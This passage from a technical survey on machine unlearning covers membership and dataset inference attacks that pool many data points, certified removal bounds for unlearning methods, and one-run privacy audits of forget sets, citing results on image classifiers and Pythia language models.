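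A strong adversary can instead test whether the share in the hidden set is unusually far from 50% in either direction. If it knows the baseline and sees all 500 photographs, its advantage is about 0.64. An evaluator could also find this leak with a weak attack by checking the gap in each run before averaging. Large gaps of opposite sign across repeated runs would suggest a leak, even if their average is near zero.

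## Experiments with attacks that combine many points

Researchers have combined points in two ways. Some attacks test a set of points that the model trained on either entirely or not at all, so every point is evidence about the same question, as in the strong adversary's game. Others test points where the model may have trained on some and not others, and use the answers already worked out to help judge the rest. The experiments below all attacked ordinary trained models, not unlearned ones, so they can only suggest how well such attacks would work after unlearning.

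### Dataset inference

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced a test of the first kind to catch stolen models. If a company suspects that a rival copied its classifier or its private training data, it checks whether the rival's classifier treats the company's training images differently from public ones. The company claims theft only if the average difference is too large to attribute to chance.

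They use a simple linear classifier to explain why attacking with many images helps. Each example has some coordinates that predict its label and D others that contain only noise, with variance σ². Training on m examples adds the noise from each of them to the classifier's weights. When the classifier later scores one of these examples, its noise matches the copy in the weights, which raises its margin, or distance from the decision boundary, by Dσ² on average. The noise from all the other examples makes the margin vary by about √(mD)σ². With D = 900 and m = 50,000, this variation is much larger than the average increase, so an attacker who sees one example is right only about 53% of the time.

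Averaging over all m training examples, and comparing the result with m unseen ones, gives the right answer with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{D}}{2\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For D = 900 the chance of error is about 10⁻²⁶. The size of the training set has dropped out of the formula, because a larger set leaves a fainter trace of each example but gives the attacker more examples to average.

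This works only if the attacker uses the whole set. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same classifier with only k examples, which multiplies the quantity in brackets by √(k/m). With 50 of the 50,000 examples, the test would be right only 63% of the time.

Deep networks memorise more than this classifier, and the experiments needed fewer examples. Maini and colleagues measured each image's margin by adding random noise in steps until the model's prediction changed. They did this 30 times per image, and a small network turned the 30 distances into one score. They then used a t-test to compare the average scores of the private and public images. For most kinds of theft, fewer than 50 private images were enough to detect it at a false-positive rate of 1%. Testing 100 images took up to 30,000 queries.

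A t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the suspect model is independent of the stolen data. With ten CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰ for a model with a different architecture trained on the stolen data, and 0.675 for an independent model.

However, the independent model had trained on the same public images that the test used for comparison, which biased the test toward finding it innocent. Szyller and colleagues removed this bias by splitting the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and training the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other. With ten images, the p-value for the independent model was about 10⁻⁸, so the test wrongly identified it as stolen. Using up to 100 images strengthened the false result. Neither a larger scoring network nor more varied comparison data solved the problem,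 which also affects an attacker who uses the wrong baseline.

They also found that real theft could be hidden by training a model on the stolen images while making it robust to small changes in its inputs. The p-value rose to 0.15, too high to support an accusation, but the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. Combining points strengthens the signal an attacker measures, but it can't recover a signal that training has removed. An unlearning method could likewise pass a set-level test based on margins and still leave traces elsewhere in the model's behaviour.

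### Sets of texts

Language models are hard to attack one text at a time, partly because they usually train on each text only once, among trillions of words. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) adapted the set-level test to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on a collection called the Pile. The Pile comes with similar texts that the models never trained on.

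The test computes 52 membership scores for every text, such as how well the model predicts it and how much this changes when typing errors are added. It splits both the suspect texts and the comparison texts into two parts. It fits a linear regression on the first part to learn which scores separate suspect texts from comparison texts, then runs a t-test on the second part to check whether the difference holds on new texts. The regression is necessary because no single score worked across all 20 subsets of the Pile.

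With 1,000 texts, the test detected training data in all 20 subsets at a p-value below 0.1, and for more than half of the subsets about 100 texts were enough. The threshold is stricter than it looks. The researchers repeated each test with ten random divisions of the texts and combined the p-values as

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i),$$

which is below 0.1 only if the ten values average about 0.01 or less. The test gave no false alarms when both sets consisted of unseen texts. But 20 comparisons without an error are still consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

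*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) measured how accuracy grows with the amount of text. The researchers combined ten scores for each paragraph into one, using 2,000 texts with known membership to set the weights. They then compared a collection's average score with the average for texts known to be unseen. They reported the AUC, which here is the probability that a collection from the training data scores higher than an unseen one.

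The results for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters are close to what independent evidence would give. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and each document adds one independent score as informative as a paragraph's, the AUC for k documents should be

$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_1)\right).$$

| Source of texts | AUC, one paragraph | AUC, 500 documents | AUC the formula predicts |
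|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.528 | 0.943 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.844 | 0.90 |
| Hacker News | 0.511 | 0.709 | 0.73 |

On the same assumptions, the best advantage for arXiv papers rises from about 0.04 with one paragraph to 0.74 with 500 documents, which is the slow, square-root kind of growth. The close match may be partly luck, since Puerto and colleagues also give a figure of 0.557 for arXiv paragraphs, which would predict an AUC of almost 1. The 1,000 unseen collections of 500 papers were also not independent, because they were drawn from only about 4,800 arXiv papers and overlapped heavily. The Hacker News result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

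Combining texts does not help when an attack does no better than chance on each text. For GitHub code, the AUC was 0.494 for a single paragraph and 0.497 for 500 documents combined. According to Puerto and colleagues, an attack needs an AUC of at least about 0.51 per paragraph for combining to help.

Fine-tuned models were much easier to attack. When a smaller Pythia model was trained further on Wikipedia articles, attacks using collections of 100 articles reached an AUC above 0.9. For a model fine-tuned to answer questions, the AUC rose from 0.793 with one question to 0.993 with 20. Many unlearning experiments on language models also use data added by fine-tuning, so a small set of examples may be enough to reveal a trace of that data.

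A stronger one-point attack would also reduce the number of texts an attacker needs. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied the likelihood-ratio attack to language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. By the formula above, an attack with an AUC of 0.6 per text would need about 40 texts to match the result for 500 arXiv papers.

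These tests also depend on the points sharing a label. Puerto and colleagues mixed unseen questions into sets of training questions. The test still classified the sets as training data when 20% of the questions were unseen, but did so only half of the time when 50% were. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers, and it also excludes cases where the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts. The problem cannot arise in the unlearning sample inference game, because all the draws come from one set, but it could arise for a photographer if the developer collected only part of their portfolio.

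### Differences that have nothing to do with training

A set-level test detects any consistent difference between two sets, whatever its cause. Researchers had reported that an attack could separate Wikipedia articles written before a model's training cutoff from later ones. Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles with others from the same period that the model had never trained on. The attack still had an AUC of 0.7, because it was detecting the age of the articles. With 50 articles in each set, an attacker who averaged the scores would almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the model had trained on the older ones.

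Maini and colleagues therefore require the suspect and comparison sets to come from the same distribution. They suggest that an author could compare a published book with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024) that a final version differs from its drafts in quality and completeness.

They also argue that publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still find the published version more familiar than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles.

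Even a perfectly matched comparison set can give the wrong false-positive rate. It shows one model's error on many texts, but the false-positive rate depends on how often models trained without the suspect text would have a low error on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of all such models happen to have a low error, while their error on every comparison text is high. An accuser relying on the comparison texts would estimate a false-positive rate of zero, when the real rate is 50%. Measuring the real rate directly would require retraining the model without the suspect text, which outsiders cannot do for a large commercial system.

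One reply is to generate the comparison texts and correct for the differences this introduces. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) does this by training one classifier on the wording alone and another that also uses the model's outputs. Generated texts differ from real ones in their wording, whereas membership affects only the model's outputs, so the method reports membership only if the second classifier finds a larger difference than the first. This reduced false positives in the paper's experiments, but it would not solve the Harry Potter problem, which, like membership, affects the model's outputs and not the wording.

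Zhang and colleagues propose a more reliable solution, in which the owner adds a random string to the data before publishing it. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in an article and later check how the model ranks that number among all the alternatives. If the model never trained on the number, every rank is equally likely, so the chance that it ranks in the top 1% is at most 1%. This holds for any model, provided the choice of number did not influence other training data.

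The same approach can combine many faint traces. Suppose a photographer hides a different random number in each of 100 captions and asks the company to unlearn them all. If the company retrains without them, about 50 of the numbers should rank in the top half of their alternatives, and the chance of 65 or more doing so is about 0.2%. The photographer doesn't need to know anything about the company's other data to use this test, as long as no copies of the numbers remain in the retain set.

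In the unlearning sample inference game, the random split and the swap largely answer the objection, but someone testing a deployed model has neither. If the company unlearned the Harry Potter books but kept the reviews, even exact retraining would yield a model that could produce the name.

Set-level tests are not established in unlearning research. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides inference-based checks into membership and non-membership inference, with no separate category for tests of whole sets. An evaluator could build a set-level test by replacing the separate guesses in both halves of the SWAP test with a t-test. This would need more trained models than a weak attack, because 1,000 forget-set photographs allow 1,000 guesses about single photographs but only 20 about separate groups of 50. Any peculiarities of the model would also affect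 all 20 guesses.

### Using some labels to infer others

Averaging scores no longer works when each point has its own label, but one point's label can still be evidence about another's. Suppose two nearly identical photographs each independently have a 50% chance of being in the training data. The model is highly confident on them with probability 0.9 if it trained on at least one, and 0.3 if it trained on neither. If the attacker sees high confidence, the probability that the first photograph was in the training data rises to 60%. If the attacker then learns that the second photograph was in the training data, that probability falls back to 50%, and if the second was not, it rises to 75%.

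*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* applies this reasoning to tens of thousands of images at once. Let M_i be 1 if image i was in the training data and 0 otherwise, and let o be the model's outputs on all the images. Ideal Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws each label from

$$\Pr(M_i \mid M_{-i},\, o),$$

where M₋ᵢ stands for the current guesses about all the other images. The researchers prove that the guesses eventually follow the correct joint distribution. However, an attacker who estimated each probability with shadow models would need to train new ones whenever the other guesses changed.

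The cascading attack replaces this process with a greedy one, which settles the easiest images first:

1. Train shadow models on random subsets of the images and run an ordinary attack, such as the likelihood-ratio attack, on every image.
2. Choose anchors, the images whose labels seem almost certain. To set the cut-offs, run the same attack on a shadow model with known training data. An image counts as a member if it scores above every non-member in that trial, and as a non-member if it scores below all but a few members.
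3. Train new shadow models that always include the anchors judged to be members and always exclude those judged to be non-members.
4. Repeat for up to ten rounds, stopping early if a round yields fewer than 30 new anchors, then run a final attack with all the shadow models.

The new shadow models have training data closer to the target's, so they give a better idea of how the target should behave on the remaining images. Unlike Gibbs sampling, the attack never revises an anchor, so a mistake can spread. On MNIST, choosing 2,437 anchors instead of 1,310 reduced the true-positive rate from 0.77% to 0.43%.

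The researchers trained each target model on half of the images and attacked all of them. These are their results for the likelihood-ratio attack with and without cascading:

| Dataset | True positives at 0.001% false positives, alone | With cascading | Balanced accuracy, alone | With cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12% | 0.77% | 51.26% | 52.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.72% | 4.42% | 58.28% | 60.91% |
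| CIFAR-10 | 2.64% | 3.86% | 62.52% | 63.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.15% | 36.74% | 82.05% | 84.89% |

Cascading lets the attacker identify many more images with near certainty, but hardly changes the average result. On CIFAR-10, the advantage rises from 0.25 to 0.28. The true-positive rates are also less certain than they look. With about 30,000 non-members in the MNIST test, a false-positive rate of 0.001% allows no false positives, so the result depends on the non-member with the highest score.

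The attack identified more members when it handled more images together. On the 60,000 MNIST images, it identified 0.12% of the members when it handled images one at a time, 0.27% in sets of 100, 0.45% in sets of 1,000 and 0.77% with all the images together. On CIFAR-100, the cascading attack ran for 71 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 10 hours for the ordinary attack. Part of the gain may come from training more shadow models, but a version that needed less computation, with 64 shadow models per round, still beat the ordinary attack for the same computing time.

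An attacker gains much more from combining points when they all share a label. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary attack identifies 23% of members with almost no false positives. Suppose an attacker drew ten images that were either all members or all non-members. If they were members and the results were independent, the attack would identify at least one of them 93% of the time. In the strong adversary's game, one reliably identified point reveals the secret bit, so the attacker has no other labels left to infer.

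Cascading could be more useful to an outsider facing a mixture of unlearned, retained and unused images. The attacker would have to apply the unlearning procedure to the shadow models too, and could include the known retained images in every shadow model's training set. But the method needs some images that are easy to identify, and successful unlearning would leave few of them. Training with differential privacy had a similar effect in the experiments. At ε = 4, the attack identified only 0.18% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.14% without cascading. A faint trace spread evenly over the forget set would leave this attack with no easily identified images to start from, although a strong adversary could still detect the trace by averaging.

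## A certified bound that holds for any number of draws

Even if an attack fails, a better attack, or the same one with more draws, might succeed. A certificate limits every attack at once. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines such a guarantee, called certified removal. A removal procedure M provides it for a learning algorithm A if, for every dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and every record x in it, the random models $M(A(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{D}, x)$ and $A(\mathcal{D} \setminus x)$ are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. As before, this means that the probability of any set of models under one procedure is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. The definition is demanding because it must hold for even the most unusual record in the least favorable dataset. Tu and colleagues use a version for whole forget sets, which requires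 the unlearned and retrained models to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for any disjoint retain and forget sets.

Guo and colleagues use a linear model to show why the condition compares distributions instead of parameters. Each record in their example has its own weight, which is zero unless the model trained on that record. Suppose training sets one weight to 5 and a removal procedure then shrinks it to 0.001. The parameters are almost identical to a retrained model's, but anyone who sees that the weight is not exactly zero knows that the record was in the training data. They could not tell this from a weight of 0.001 if retrained models also had small random weights, so certified methods usually add noise.

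### Why the number of draws does not matter

For a fixed split and secret bit, the same adversary plays once against an unlearned model and once against a retrained one. The sample oracle behaves identically in both games because its draws depend only on the split and the bit. Once the list of photographs it returns and the adversary's own random choices are fixed, the adversary's answer depends only on the model. The models for which it answers "test set" form a set S, and the certificate limits how much the probability of S can differ between unlearning and retraining. Averaging over all possible lists and random choices preserves the inequality.

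The list can contain one photograph or a million, and the adversary can decide while drawing when to stop. It can query the model without limit, read the parameters and use any amount of computation. More draws help an adversary use the information in one model, but the certificate limits how much information that model can contain about the forget set. The argument does not cover an adversary who also has a copy of the original model, because that copy depends on the forget set too.

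### From the certificate to the advantage

Tu and colleagues convert the certificate into a limit on advantage. Let u be the probability that the adversary answers "test set" against the unlearned model, and r the same probability against the retrained model, with the same split and secret bit. The certificate gives u ≤ e^ε r + δ. Applied to the answer "forget set", it also gives 1 − r ≤ e^ε(1 − u) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging yields

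$$u - r \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} \;=\; 1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} \;=:\; \tau.$$

The same limit applies to r − u. Tu and colleagues derive τ with a longer argument that uses the two kinds of error in a hypothesis test.

Now average over all splits. Let u_F and u_T be the averages of u when the oracle draws from the forget set and the test set, and define r_F and r_T in the same way for retraining. The advantage against the unlearning method is |u_F − u_T|, and

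$$|u_F - u_T| \;\le\; |u_F - r_F| + |r_F - r_T| + |r_T - u_T| \;\le\; \tau + 0 + \tau.$$

The middle term is zero because retraining always has zero advantage. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{UL}) \le 2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right), \qquad \mathcal{Q}(\mathrm{UL}) \ge \frac{4 - 4\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} - 1.$$

This proof assumes nothing about retraining except that the retrained model depends only on the retain set. The bound therefore also holds for certificates that compare the unlearned model with another model built only from the retain set.

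Comparing the two halves of a swapped pair directly gives a smaller bound. Keep the oracle drawing from the same set F in both halves. In one half the method has unlearned F, and in the other it has unlearned T, but both unlearned models must be close to the same retrained model. If u and u′ are the adversary's probabilities of answering "test set" in the two halves, the certificate gives 1 − r ≤ e^ε(1 − u) + δ and r ≤ e^ε u′ + δ. Together these imply

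$$u - u' \;\le\; 1 - (1 - 2\delta)\,e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The same limit holds for draws from T. The advantage over the pair is at most the average of the two differences, so the limit also applies to that advantage and to its average over all pairs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues make a similar comparison when they audit unlearning algorithms. For δ = 0, two models that are each within ε of the same retrained model are within 2ε of each other.

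With δ = 0, the two bounds on the advantage are:

| ε | Bound of Tu and colleagues | Bound from swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| ln 3 (about 1.10) | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | No information | 0.86 |
| 5 | No information | 0.99 |

The advantage cannot exceed 1, so the bound of Tu and colleagues is uninformative when ε is ln 3 or more. The swapped-pair bound stays below 1, but at ε = 5 it would still allow an almost perfect attack.

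A small ε rules out the faint traces that a strong adversary can exploit. Suppose again that the model is highly confident on 55% of 500 forget-set photographs but only 50% of unseen ones. An adversary that sees all 500 has an advantage of about 0.74. A method certified with δ = 0 and ε below about 1.35 cannot allow an advantage that large. With ε = 0.1, the method would have to reduce the gap from five percentage points to about half a point. With a larger forget set, the gap would have to be even smaller.

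A certificate also covers leaks that a single draw cannot reveal. When unlearning undershot in half of the training runs and overshot in the other half, the confidence signal gave a weak adversary no advantage but gave a strong adversary an advantage of about 0.64. With δ = 0, a certificate rules out this leak if ε is below about 1.02.

### Measured advantage in linear models

Tu and colleagues tested the theorem on the removal method of Guo and colleagues, which works for linear models with a convex loss. The method adds a random linear term **b**·**w** to the training loss, where **w** is the vector of weights and **b** is noise. To delete a record, it takes one Newton step,

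$$\mathbf{w}^- = \mathbf{w}^* + H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where **w**\* is the trained weight vector, Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. In least-squares regression, this step lands exactly on the retrained model, so ε is zero even without noise. In logistic regression it lands nearby and leaves a small gradient, called the residual, which might reveal something about the deleted record.

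The weights after the Newton step are exactly what retraining would have produced with a slightly different noise vector **b**. If the residual is small compared with the noise, that other **b** was almost as likely as the actual one, so an observer cannot reliably tell which procedure produced the weights. The algorithm adds up upper bounds on the residuals and retrains the model when the total exceeds a budget proportional to ε.

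The experiment used a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 8s in MNIST, with δ = 0.0001. Such a small δ hardly changes the bounds:

| ε | Measured weak advantage | Bound of Tu and colleagues | Bound from swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The measured advantage rises with ε, but it is roughly 50 to 100 times smaller than the bounds. It is also close to the 0.002 that Tu and colleagues measured for retraining, whose true advantage is zero. The result at ε = 0.3 could therefore be mostly random error.

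Loose theory probably explains a large part of the gap. The swapped-pair bound removes some slack from the last step of the argument, but ε itself may be a much larger source of slack. Guo and colleagues found that their limits on the residual were far above its true size, even when calculated from the data at hand, and their worst-case limits were several orders of magnitude higher still. Because the algorithm's noise must be based on a proven limit, it is larger than these particular digits require, and the unlearned model is probably much closer to a retrained one than its nominal ε suggests.

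The attacks may also have been poor, or they may have had little to detect because a linear model has limited capacity to memorise individual digits. Tu and colleagues gave no score for doing nothing, as in their comparison of MNIST networks.

The use of a single draw could also matter. Suppose the advantage of 0.010 at ε = 0.8 came from a yes-or-no signal that is positive for about half of the digits. An adversary that knew the baseline and saw 1,000 different digits from the hidden set could reach an advantage of about 0.25, still well below either bound. The four measurements are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but attacks with many draws and a model left unchanged would help.

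Tu and colleagues also looked for the predicted trend in CIFAR-10 networks trained with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues explain that such a model satisfies certified removal of one record even if the developer does nothing when a request arrives, because no single record had much influence on it. Without any unlearning, the networks scored an Unlearning Quality of 0.972 at ε = 50, 0.960 at ε = 150 and 0.932 at ε = 600. The scores fall as the privacy guarantee weakens, as the theory suggests, but they cannot test the bound, because even at ε = 50, e^−ε is about 2 × 10⁻²² and the certificate permits an advantage indistinguishable from 1.

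Tu and colleagues chose such large values because accuracy dropped sharply at smaller ones. Even at ε = 50, the classifier was right only 48.5% of the time, compared with 66% without privacy. These values of ε also apply to the removal of one record, whereas the theorem requires a certificate for the whole forget set.

### One record or the whole forget set

A guarantee for one record weakens when it has to cover many. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard differential privacy rule that a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is (kε, ke^{kε}δ)-private for k records.

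Suppose a certificate guarantees ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 for one record. For a photographer's 40 pictures, ε becomes 0.4 and δ about 0.0006, which limits the advantage to about 0.33. For a forget set of 1,000 records, ε becomes 10 and δ exceeds 1, so the same certificate, which looks very strong for one record, places no limit on a strong adversary.

Certified unlearning methods can avoid this loss by covering the whole forget set directly. Although Guo and colleagues define certified removal for one record, their algorithm's running total covers every record deleted since the model was last trained. The worst-case limit on the residual grows in proportion to the number of records if the algorithm removes them one at a time, but roughly with the square of that number if it removes them in one batch, because it then calculates H only once. Ten records removed together can therefore use about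 a hundred times as much of the budget as one record.

Koloskova and colleagues use a definition that covers any forget set, including a cluster such as all the photographs of one person. The noise they add depends on the greatest possible distance between two starting models, so the same ε applies whether the developer deletes one record or a tenth of the data. Anyone relying on a certificate should check how many records it covers at the stated ε and whether later deletions will weaken it.

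### The cost of certification

For linear models, the main drawback is lower accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise scenes in a million photographs, using features from a network trained on other data. Supporting more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took less than 1/250 of the time of retraining.

The amount of computation can also depend on how strongly the training penalises large weights. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the number of passes through the retained data grows as a larger fraction of the data is removed and as the regularisation coefficient shrinks. A stricter privacy target adds relatively few passes.

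Guo and colleagues' method needs a convex loss, so it does not support deep networks. It can still certify the last layer alone if the earlier layers were trained without the private data.

### Certified methods for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues certify whole networks without any assumptions about the loss. Their main method has three stages:

1. Shrink the vector of trained parameters if its length exceeds a fixed limit.
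2. Train on the retain set for a number of steps, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise to all the parameters at every step.
3. Fine-tune the model on the retain set in the ordinary way, without noise.

The certificate compares this model with one that goes through the same stages after retraining. The limit in the first stage keeps the two starting points from being too far apart, and the noise in the second makes it hard to tell which one the developer started from. The third stage cannot reveal anything more about the forget set, because it uses only the noisy model and retained data.

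Koloskova and colleagues tested the method with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 after deleting a random tenth of the data. On CIFAR-10, a network with about 20,000 parameters reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. The reduction in passes was smaller for a classifier with three trainable layers on top of a pretrained network. This classifier reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, after 32 passes instead of 34. Training with differential privacy never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 within 50 passes, even with ε = 50 for the forget set. The method certifies unlearning for non-convex models, but ε = 1 still allows a strong adversary an advantage of up to 0.63.

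The method works less well on larger networks because noise in every parameter adds up. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image-recognition transformer. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of fine-tuning. They reduced this loss of accuracy by dividing the parameters into blocks and adding noise to one block at a time. They also based the noise on the likely distance between the original and retrained models, which is much smaller than the worst case. However, they estimated that distance from experiments, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is right.

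Dolgova and Stich also argue that a certificate covering every possible starting model cannot guarantee both high accuracy and a large saving over retraining. Such a certificate must also cover a model with random parameters. If unlearning a trained model at ε = 1 misses the target accuracy 10% of the time, the same procedure started from random parameters would miss it at most about 27% of the time. Training from random parameters on the retain set is retraining, so a fast unlearning procedure would also be a fast way to retrain. This suggests that the savings Koloskova and colleagues found come partly from comparing against a slow retraining recipe. The argument does not apply to certificates that cover only the starting models that training is likely to produce.

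*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) instead goes back to a checkpoint saved earlier in training, continues training on the retain set alone, and adds noise once at the end. Going back further takes more computation but requires less noise, because the result is closer to that of retraining. With the other settings fixed, the noise has to grow at least in proportion to the number of deleted records.

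Mu and Klabjan's proof assumes that the gradients have a known maximum size and change at a limited rate, and that every training step uses the whole dataset. In their experiments, they estimated the two gradient limits by sampling and trained on large batches instead of the whole dataset. The theorem is sound, but it does not strictly certify the networks they tested.

One of those networks classified celebrities' faces as male or female. Mu and Klabjan deleted every photograph of a few randomly chosen people, which is closer to a real request than deleting scattered images. After going back through 74% of the training, the model's AUC on test photographs was 0.953, compared with 0.984 for retraining. A one-point membership attack had an AUC of 0.533 against it, and between 0.58 and 0.62 against three uncertified methods. They fixed the amount of noise for this comparison instead of choosing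 it to achieve a particular ε, so the results do not show how much protection a given certificate provides.

Even a correct proof may not cover the model that a company releases, because software rounds its calculations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, point out that rounding errors can accumulate over many deletions, so the stored equations may no longer match the retained data even if the software solves them perfectly. Their system calculates a guaranteed limit on the error in the finished model before release. Its incremental version works for ridge regression, a linear method, on top of a fixed network, so the check doesn't cover most of the network.

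## Audits that turn guesses into evidence against a guarantee

A certificate limits what any attack can achieve, so a single attack that exceeds the limit refutes it. An attack that stays within the limit doesn't prove the certificate correct, because a better attack might exceed it. In an audit, the auditor runs an attack, counts its correct guesses and calculates how large ε must be for that many to be plausible. This gives a lower bound on the true ε, whereas a proof gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the proven upper bound, the proof or the software almost certainly contains a mistake.

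The simplest audit calculates this bound from an attack's two error rates, much as the organisers of the NeurIPS competition estimated ε for each photograph. Measuring both rates accurately takes hundreds of training runs, which is too much computation for a large model.

### One-run auditing

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, obtained the same kind of evidence from a single run by randomising many records at once. Their method audits differentially private training:

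1. Choose a set of test examples, called canaries, and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the rest of the data.
3. Score each canary, for example by how much training reduced the model's error on it.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and abstain on the others.
5. Count the correct guesses.

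Earlier researchers had also attacked many records in one model, but they had no proof that this gave valid bounds, because guesses about the same model are not independent. Steinke and colleagues supplied one. Before training, the odds that a canary is included are even. If training is differentially private with δ = 0, no model is more than e^ε times as probable with the canary as without it. Seeing the model can therefore raise the odds to at most e^ε to 1, even for someone who knows how all the other coins landed. The number W of correct guesses out of r then satisfies

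$$\Pr[W \ge v] \;\le\; \Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\!\left(r, \tfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right) \ge v\right].$$

For example, an auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can rule out any ε below about 1.6 with 95% confidence. The 95% means that, whatever the true ε is, at most 5% of such audits will report a lower bound above it. A 90% success rate corresponds to an ε of about 2.2, but the bound is lower because the auditor may have been lucky. More guesses at the same success rate would narrow this gap.

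Steinke and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 classifiers with proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. These audits used artificial canaries and every intermediate step of training. Audits that used only real images and the final model gave weaker bounds, especially when the model also trained on many other images. According to *UniAud* (2025), such black-box audits may understate the real risk.

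Adding canaries does not always help, because a model may not have the capacity to memorise them all. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin flips as bits sent through a noisy channel, and uses this to work out when one run is enough.

### Auditing a whole forget set

A bound for one record is a poor test of a certificate that covers a whole forget set. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore extended the method to forget sets. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, 40,500 photographs always stay in the training data and another 4,500, divided into m batches, are candidates for unlearning. Each run has four steps:

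1. Choose half of the batches at random. A hidden sign vector S records +1 for each chosen batch and −1 for each of the others.
2. Train on the retained photographs and the chosen batches, then unlearn the chosen batches.
3. Using the unlearned model, guess +1 for r/2 batches and −1 for another r/2, and abstain on the rest. The number r is the guess budget.
4. Count the correct guesses, V.

The model never trains on the batches marked −1, so the two groups correspond to the forget and test sets of the unlearning sample inference game. But here the auditor sees both groups mixed together.

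The next step connects V to ε. Retraining uses only the 40,500 retained photographs, so the retrained model has the same distribution whatever S is. As with swapped pairs, a certificate with δ = 0 therefore keeps the unlearned models for any two sign vectors within 2ε of each other. The auditor learns about S only through the unlearned model. For any guess t and any sign vectors s and s′, therefore,

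$$\Pr[\text{guess } t \mid S = s] \;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{guess } t \mid S = s'].$$

This condition is called local differential privacy, here with parameter 2ε. It applies to every pair of secrets, including sign vectors that differ in every position. If there are M equally likely sign vectors, Bayes' rule limits how probable any one of them can become once the guess is known:

$$\Pr[S = s \mid \text{guess } t] \;\le\; \frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon} + M - 1}.$$

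Six batches have 20 balanced sign vectors, so a blind guess at the whole pattern is right 5% of the time. If a certificate with ε = 1 holds, the auditor can guess the pattern correctly at most 28% of the time. Ten correct guesses in a row would then have a probability of at most about 0.000003, so the auditor could reject the certificate. At 95% confidence, ten correct guesses in ten runs would rule out any ε below about 2.0.

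For guesses that are only partly right, Sarmasarkar and colleagues cap the probability of u correct guesses by counting the sign vectors that agree with the guess in exactly u places and multiplying that count by the same limit. They then combine the runs using a Chernoff bound, a standard bound on how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value. The auditor reports the largest ε at which the observed average would have a probability of at most 5%.

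### Pooling guesses about single photographs

The calculation is valid even if the guesses are dependent or the attack's statistical model is wrong. An auditor can therefore judge each photograph separately and still draw a valid conclusion about the whole set.

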